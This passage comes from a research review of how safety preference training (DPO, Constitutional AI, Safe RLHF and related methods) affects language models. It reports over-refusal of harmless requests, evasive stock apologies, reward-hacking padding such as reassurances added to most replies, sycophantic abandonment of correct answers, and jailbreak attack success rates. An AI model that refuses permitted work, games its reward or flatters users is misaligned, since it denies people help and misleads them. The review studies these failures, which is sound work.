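Yang and colleagues saw replies become irrelevant when they trained LLaMA-7B on opposed prompts that concerned only harm. Each prompt asked for a harmless, non-toxic, ethical or inoffensive response, or for its opposite. GPT-4 judged the trained model's replies less harmful than the original model's 80.8% of the time, but the replies were often unrelated to the conversation. Many of the test conversations already contained toxic talk, and changing the subject is an easy way to avoid adding to it.

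The researchers don't report how many replies were irrelevant. Their win rate couldn't have revealed the problem, because in this experiment they asked GPT-4 to judge only harm.

In their most extreme case, LLaMA-30B judged response pairs with the help of few-shot examples, and they trained LLaMA-7B on its labels. GPT-4 then compared this model with the one trained on pairs that LLaMA-30B had written from opposed prompts.

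| GPT-4's question | Preferred the judge-trained model | Preferred the opposed-prompts model |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more harmless? | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Which is more helpful? | 43.1% | 56.9% |

The judge-trained model developed a stock reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised, said it wasn't sure how it could help and offered to ask some questions. It gave almost the same reply to users who wanted to break into a storage shed, insult Filipinos or get Eminem's phone number. When a user asked how to make deep-dish pizza, it said only that it knew how, but that it would take lots of time.

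Yang and colleagues suspect that the few-shot examples were the cause. They had borrowed these from Constitutional AI, and the examples dealt only with harmlessness, so they may have outweighed the principles that also covered helpfulness. A comparison with the same 30B judge without examples supports this, since the model trained with it didn't collapse in this way.

The judge with examples nevertheless produced the reward model that agreed more often with crowdworkers about harm. A developer who chose a judge by that agreement alone would have ended up with the model that was worse at conversation.

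The way the researchers chose their training settings may have contributed. For each method, they kept the KL penalty and number of training steps that produced the highest average score from that method's own reward model. A model can get a high average score by giving the same high-scoring apology in response to every prompt.

### Evasion and comfort in Constitutional AI

Human judges can cause the same problem. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and the assistant trained on their feedback often responded to sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

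One aim of Constitutional AI was to remove this evasiveness, and Bai and colleagues describe the resulting model as virtually never evasive. It usually explained its objection to a harmful request instead of ending the discussion.

With too much training, however, some of this model's replies became overly harsh. It also developed stock phrases of its own, and might include reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and explained why racism is harmful. It then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

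The first part of that reply answers the question well, but the rest is padding that presumably scored highly with the reward model. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people, or here a training algorithm, optimise for it.

### A loss in the second turn

Zhang used MT-Bench to measure how much the replication of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B worsened the model's ordinary conversation. In this test, the model answers a general question and a follow-up, and a judge model scores each answer out of 10.

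| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The average MT-Bench score fell by 9.8%, and about four-fifths of the loss came in the second turn. Zhang notes that the safer model may decline some toxic questions, but most MT-Bench questions involve tasks like writing, maths and code, so refusals probably don't explain most of the drop.

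The looping farewells that Zhang found in this model are a more plausible explanation. If the first answer ends in a string of good wishes, they become part of the input for the follow-up question, and the model may continue in the same way. Another possibility is that the model partly lost its ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Its additional training used only provocative questions, whereas Bai and colleagues included ordinary requests for help at both stages of theirs. Zhang tested neither explanation. As with the attack success rate, fine-tuning on revisions may account for part of the change.

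### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Researchers usually test for it with safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. XSTest is a well-known collection of such questions.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared several kinds of safety training on Llama-3.1-8B. One of them, ORPO, is a contrastive method that fine-tunes the model on the preferred response while pushing it away from the dispreferred one. The table gives the attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests and the share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused.

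| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rates and fewer needless refusals than either form of fine-tuning. This suggests that contrasting preferred and rejected answers isn't the main cause of over-refusal, and that imitating safe answers can cause more of it. But the model trained with ORPO still refused almost six times as many safe questions as it had before training.

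In Arabic, DPO moved refusal rates in opposite directions for different models. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. They then ran DPO with 10,000 pairs in which a refusal ranked above a harmful answer and 10,000 in which a helpful answer ranked above a refusal. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

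| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

After DPO, Llama refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often, while the other three models refused both less often. The training had a larger effect on how readily the models refused than on how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones. ALLaM had the worst trade-off, because its refusal rate fell by four points on harmful prompts but barely fell on harmless ones.

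In another version of the experiment, the pairs for harmless prompts contained two helpful answers, so none marked a refusal as the worse choice. Two Llama runs that differed in the order of the training file refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The training software reshuffled the examples, and each order was run only once, so the order may not have caused the difference. Still, the results show that over-refusal can vary widely between nearly identical training runs.

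A reply may be useless even if it isn't a refusal. When people checked 44 replies that hadn't effectively refused harmful prompts, they classed 25 as harmful, six as confused or irrelevant, and the rest as partial refusals or safe redirections. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would therefore make the attack success rate too high, while counting only the harmful replies would treat the irrelevant ones as successes for safety.

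### A narrower range of answers

Preference training can also leave a model with fewer different things to say. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how this follows from the KL-penalised objective. If a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, the best model's probability for it is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

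With a beta of 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and 80% of raters prefer the first. The odds in favour of the first rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to one, so the trained model gives it 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, and lower values exaggerate the preference even more.

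A developer may want such a lopsided result when two answers differ in harm, but it is less desirable when raters only slightly prefer one of two good answers or one of two synonyms.

After Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data, the model's short stories about a doctor and a relative kept reusing the same doctor's name, Amelia, and the same family relationship. Raising the temperature, which makes each token more random, made the stories more varied but also filled them with non-words.

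Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other, with weight β, keeps the model near the reference model. In DPO form, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. If α is twice β, the best model's probabilities are the square roots of those DPO would have given, rescaled to sum to 1. In the noisy-neighbour example, apologies fall from 71% to 60%, useful answers rise from 29% to 39%, and harmful ones rise from 0.02% to 1%. This spreads the probability more evenly but keeps the answers in the same order, so the apology is still the most likely.

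GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that the best model would give all good answers equally often. If the apology and the useful answer both counted as good, the model would give each about half the time. That improves on 71% apologies, but the method doesn't favour useful answers over unhelpful ones unless the reward scores them differently.

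*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3 after each stage of its training to find out when models lose variety. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the original pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Remaining |
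|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, but fine-tuning had already left Think with little. The two versions were also trained on different preference data, and only Instruct's included pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The figures show that DPO can narrow a model's answers, but they don't measure the effect of training on harm, because few of the pairs for either version concerned harm.

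The answers became alike in meaning while their wording stayed varied, so a count of distinct phrases could miss the similarity. On a story-writing task, 16 samples from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 different stories, and 16 from the finished models to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, so each reader may get a better story even though the stories resemble one another.

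Some of the lost diversity consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the decline in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

### Judging more than harm

The most obvious remedy is to ask the judge about helpfulness as well. Suppose the judge in the noisy-neighbour example also scores helpfulness. It gives 1 to the tyre-slashing answer, which grants the user's wish, 0.8 to the complaint advice and 0 to the apology. Adding the two scores for each answer gives totals of 1, 1.6 and 1. With a beta of 0.1, the complaint advice now gets 99% of the probability.

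Bai and colleagues tried a version of this by rewriting some of their principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive responses. From reading samples, they thought the model's replies seemed to improve, but they don't report how many were preachy or formulaic.

The main experiment by Yang and colleagues offers some support, because several of its cues asked for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. People who compared the trained 7B model with the original LLaMA-7B on provocative prompts rated the trained model higher for both harmlessness and helpfulness. Its helpfulness score was 5.30, against 3.70 for the original, which was not very helpful to begin with.

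Relevance also matters to readers. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 people assessed responses that a model had rewritten to remove harm. They favoured rewrites that preserved the original context and penalised even minor grammatical errors. An AI judge that checks only for remaining harm would miss both lost context and grammatical errors.

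Adding a criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it well. Lyu and Rahmani had their AI judge use the same verdicts and ranking as their rule-based system, yet only the rule-based labels made the model less over-cautious.

Even that improvement was small, given that most of the original training pairs had a helpful answer ranked above an unjustified refusal. Lyu and Rahmani also checked only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the extra answers may have been poor.

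### Adding ordinary requests

A developer can also mix in data that trains the model to be helpful. Bai and colleagues did this throughout. The extra prompts they generated for reinforcement learning were almost evenly split between requests for help (474,300) and attempts to provoke harmful output (491,142).

Zbib and colleagues trained their five models only on refusals, without such a mixture, though they used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. Three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two were by the thirtieth.

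Adding helpful answers to the training data restored the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the right proportion varied by model. When refusals made up 30% of the data, ALLaM refused 28.1% of harmless prompts and 94.7% of harmful ones. Cutting refusals to 5% lowered these figures to 17.7% and 92.4%, which is a good tradeoff. With the same 5% mixture, Fanar, another Arabic model, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts.

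Helpfulness data can also undo safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers to their own questions. After training on these general preferences, the models' refusal rate for harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points across three tests, and by 15.5 points on the unsafe questions in XSTest. In a second group of models, which differed in the last stretch of pretraining, the rate fell by 6.8 points overall.

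In the noisy-neighbour example, if helpfulness counts five times as much as harmlessness, the totals become 5 for the tyre-slashing answer, 4.8 for the complaint advice and 1 for the apology. The tyre-slashing answer then gets 94% of the probability.

### A limit on harm

Instead of choosing in advance how much harmlessness should count, a developer can set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The objective for each response becomes

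$$h(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where h is the helpfulness score, c is the harm score and λ is the weight on harm. Training raises λ while the model's average harm is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Constrained DPO, from 2024, uses the same idea without reinforcement learning. It ranks responses by h − λc, trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, measures the harm in the model's new responses and adjusts λ before the next round.

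The three answers in the example keep their helpfulness scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and we assign them harm scores of 1, 0.2 and 0. The table shows the best model for different limits, with a beta of 0.1.

| Limit on average harm | Weight on harm, λ | Slash the tyres | Make a complaint | Apologise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 4.55 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

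A limit of 0.25 gives a mostly useful model, because the model gets no extra reward for apologising when a useful answer is already safe enough. But the limit applies to the average across answers, so the model can still give the harmful answer 6% of the time. The useful answer alone can't meet a limit of 0.10, so the model apologises half the time to bring the average down.

A later method, SafeDPO, avoids averages by labelling each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response always beats an unsafe one, and if both are safe, the more helpful one wins. This ranking would put the complaint advice above the apology as long as the judge labelled both safe. If the judge labelled the complaint advice unsafe, the apology would win and the model would again learn to apologise.

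## How different should the two responses be?

The two responses in a pair should differ clearly in harmfulness and as little as possible in anything else, such as style, length or which model wrote them. This recommendation best fits the published results, which seem to conflict. Some researchers find that pairs work better when the responses are very dissimilar, and others get their best results from nearly identical responses, but they were often measuring different kinds of similarity.

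### The case for a wide gap

When two responses are similar, a weak judge labels them almost at random, so RLCD uses opposed prompts to make them more different. Training on such a pair can also lower the probability of both responses, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals.

Experiments on general ability also favour a clear gap in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes generating 200 answers to each prompt and pairing them by their reward scores. Training on pairs with nearly equal scores worked poorly. The best pairs usually had a preferred answer two standard deviations above the average score and a dispreferred answer two standard deviations below it. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the dispreferred one worked less well.

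Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated each model's answers for quality from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps added little. Two datasets paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32B or 14B model, and training on these made the model worse. Both answers in a pair became less probable during that training, which looks like likelihood displacement.

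Part of the apparent benefit of a wide gap may come from better preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the gap and the quality of the preferred response separately. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same preferred responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

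### The case for a narrow one

DPO can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and dispreferred responses, including differences that nobody wanted it to learn. Pan and colleagues prove that when the two responses in each pair are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

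where π_w and π_l are the probabilities of finding y among the preferred and the dispreferred responses.

Suppose the preferred responses use bullet points 60% of the time, the dispreferred ones use them 40% of the time, and the two sets are otherwise alike. If the reference model uses bullet points in half its answers and beta is 0.1, the model that is optimal under the training objective uses them in 99.97%. Real training stops well short of this but pushes the model in the same direction.

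Geng and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote about 5.9 bold headings per answer, and trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. The model then wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, training barely changed the number.

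In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the responses in a pair should differ only in what matters. Their method, CLAIR, samples an answer from the model being trained and has a stronger model improve it while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response. In one example, the model had miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a list, and the revision corrected the number and kept most of the other text.

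They compared CLAIR with three other kinds of pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts for each. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo did the revising and most of the judging. The table shows the largest gain on MixEval-Hard, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, at any of 18 checkpoints. "Shared tokens" is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. The last column uses the version of anchored preference optimization that raises the preferred response's probability.

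| Pairs | Shared tokens | Gain with DPO | Gain with anchored loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: own answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the model's own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over the model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

CLAIR ranked first only with the anchored loss. With DPO, it did worse than judged pairs of the model's own answers, although the two were almost level in a later version of the test, at 5.05 and 5.20 points.

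The comparison between the first and last rows is more informative, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response in both. With both losses in the table, revising the model's answer worked much better than writing a new one. A new answer differs from the original in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, and contrastive training can pick up any of them. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, new answers produced the larger gain, 2.45 points compared with 0.65 for revisions. These tests didn't measure harm, so they don't show that CLAIR makes a model safer.

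### Whose answers make a model safer

The most direct evidence about harm comes from *More is Less*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in the SafeRLHF dataset and trained each model on each set with DPO.

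To measure harm, they gave the trained models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column averages their results for the individual models.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Chosen by | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 16% | 14% |
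| From a pool of 11 models | From the same pool | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| From SafeRLHF | From SafeRLHF | People | 27% | 26% |
| From a pool of six small models | From the same pool | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 56% | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 50% | 55% |
| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | Model's own | Fixed rule | 64% | 57% |

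Each of the six models had its lowest attack success rate when trained on pairs of its own responses. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The human-labelled pairs differ in both who judged the responses and which models wrote them, since their responses came from several versions of a model called Alpaca. The comparison therefore does not show that a reward model judges harm better than people do. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between 16% and 27% is small for a test with 100 requests, though the other five models show a gap in the same direction.

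The rows that use a reward model come closer to isolating the effect of which model wrote the responses. Drawing responses from 11 models instead of one raised the average attack success rate by about 8 points, while always preferring GPT-4o's answer to the model's own raised it by about 40 points. Most of the increase therefore came with the fixed preference for one model's answers.

A fixed rule can damage training by making the writer's style a perfect guide to the label and by making some labels wrong, since the model's own answer is sometimes the safer one. *InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a test on general prompts in which researchers paired stronger models' answers with the model's own, then removed many of the wrong labels by dropping any pair in which the stronger model's answer had the lower reward. Training still went worse than with the model's own answers alone, which suggests that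 wrong labels aren't the whole problem.

Wang and colleagues report no attack success rate for the models before DPO, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to help. GPT-4o also scored some answers harshly. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, one trained model only described what such a script should be able to do, and GPT-4o gave the answer a 5. The rates may therefore partly measure how readily the models refuse, and the study didn't test for needless refusals.

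The choice of pairs barely affected average scores on general benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% across five benchmarks, whichever pairs it trained on. But those scores come from separate models trained on general prompts instead of SafeRLHF's, so they don't show whether the safer models kept their other abilities. Some individual scores also changed more than the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on the original general pairs, and 37% after training on GPT-4o's answers paired with Mistral's own.

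### Telling the responses apart

To find out why borrowed answers did so badly, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise preferred responses. A linear classifier represents a text as numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect only fairly simple patterns. If it can tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones, the two groups are linearly separable.

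When GPT-4o's answers were paired with the model's own, the classifier scored nearly every preferred response close to 1 and nearly every dispreferred one close to 0. When both responses came from the model, the scores overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within a few steps. DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so the model could learn little more from them. Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing style instead of what makes an answer safe.

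They then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for every model and set of pairs. Attack success was lowest where the classifier did moderately well. They propose that very easy pairs can lead the model to learn shortcuts, while the responses in very hard pairs differ too little in safety or are labeled inconsistently.

This middle range describes their datasets, but it isn't yet a target for developers. The datasets also differed in several other ways, and separability doesn't show which difference between the responses the classifier is using. A classifier could very easily separate polite refusals from the bomb-making instructions they were paired with, using exactly the difference a developer wants the model to learn.

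Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by controlling three obvious differences, one at a time, in the pairs that set human-preferred answers against the model's own. Training on these pairs had given an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average length of the two groups, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, these changes could all be due to chance. None of the three features explains the effect alone, but nobody controlled them together or repeated the test on the GPT-4o pairs.

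### What a strong and a weak writer pass on

A difference between the two models that write the responses can affect training even when no single pair shows it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that when users objected to a correct answer, Olmo 3's 7B model abandoned it in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after. In half of the DPO data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

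The researchers found no pair in which the preferred answer gave in to a mistaken user. Yet a model trained on only the Qwen pairs gave in 35% of the time, and reversing their labels cut this to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. If the same is true of safety training, controlling length or formatting would leave much of the difference between writers.

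Geng and colleagues saw something similar with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After training on pairs in which a 3B Qwen model's response was preferred to a 1.5B model's, a model's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect this happened because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. That can't be the full explanation, since training on responses from two Llama models also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the preferred model was harder to jailbreak. The training prompts were also mostly general, so they may have taught the model little about safety.

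Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature of style predicts the label when one writer always wins:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert$$

Here p_w and p_l are the rates at which the two writers use the feature. If one writer uses bullet points 60% of the time and the other 40%, bullet points predict the label with 60% accuracy. More data doesn't help, because every pair repeats the same bias. With many writers who each win some comparisons and lose others, the bias should largely cancel out.

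Style can identify which model wrote a response almost perfectly. Curci and colleagues gave a classifier only 11 formatting features, such as the use of bold text, from answers to school maths problems. For one pair of models, it always ranked the preferred model's answers above the other's. For another pair, it did so 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also compared such pairs with an existing dataset in which an AI judge ranked many models' answers. Training on the judged data raised a small OLMo model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on pairs with one fixed winner lowered it by 0.14 points. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models tested, but scores stayed well below those from the judged data. But Geng and colleagues matched a judged dataset using a single pair of small models, so fixed pairs don't always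 fail on general tasks.

### Separating the two kinds of difference

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put the wanted and unwanted differences into one measure. They divide the gap in reward by the total distance between the responses:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The rewards come from a reward model, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs each have a reward gap of 1. If e is 100 and p is 20 for the first pair, and they are 400 and 100 for the second, the first pair scores about four times as high.

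Experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat show that the reward gap and the distance between responses both matter. Choosing pairs from the model's own answers using both gave a win rate of 22.4% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Choosing them only for their similarity gave 14.8%, not far above the model's 12.6% before this training. Similarity between the two responses therefore helps little if it removes the difference the model is supposed to learn.

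In a second comparison, Huang and Goyal varied only the labels. They paired answers from Gemma and Mistral models, and either had a reward model choose the winner or always preferred Gemma's answer. Llama-3.2-1B reached a win rate of 20.0% with the reward model's labels and 10.3% with the fixed rule, which was worse than before training. Models trained under the fixed rule also picked up features of Gemma's style, such as its emojis.

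The responses may not need to come from the model being trained, as long as the same model writes both. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better with pairs written by Gemma (24.6%) than with pairs it wrote itself (22.8%), but Llama-2-7B-Chat did much better with its own. When one model writes both responses, differences between the preferred and rejected groups can come only from the labelling. Those differences can still reflect the judge's biases, such as favouring responses that apologise.

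Razin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained models on their own responses but got opposite results on harm. The difference in harm between paired responses may explain why. Razin and colleagues used models that already refused most dangerous requests, so most pairs contained two refusals and differed little in harm. Wang and colleagues used models with less safety training and had a reward model pick the best and worst of several samples, which probably left a larger difference in harm. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer also tend to have low CHES scores, so they carry less risk of displacement.

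*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a method that follows this logic. For safety prompts, the judge scored the model's own responses from 1 to 5. The developers kept a pair only if the better response scored above 3 and the two scores differed by at least one point. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This recipe is harder to use once a model rarely writes harmful answers. One way around this is to use opposed prompts, so that a single model still writes both responses. If the model can't write a good answer either, a stronger model can minimally revise its answer, which should introduce fewer unwanted differences than writing a new one. Another option is to mix in some on-policy data. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised a model's win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good,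 but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

### Which combinations have been tested

Researchers have tested how harmful output changes when response pairs come from a model's own judged responses, mixed pools, fixed pairs of writers or opposed prompts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested minimal revisions by a stronger model, but measured only their effect on general ability. In the closest test on harm, Zhang, Jiang and Zou had models rewrite their own toxic text, but the rewrites came from the model being trained rather than a stronger one, and they weren't always minimal.

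There is less evidence about fluency. Wang and colleagues didn't measure it, so their safest models may have written better or worse than the others. The rewriting experiment gave mixed results.

Training on nearly identical responses doesn't guarantee fluent output either. In most of the *TD-DPO* pairs, one reply was a light edit of the other, yet plain DPO still made the model more repetitive, possibly because the preferred replies were longer on average.
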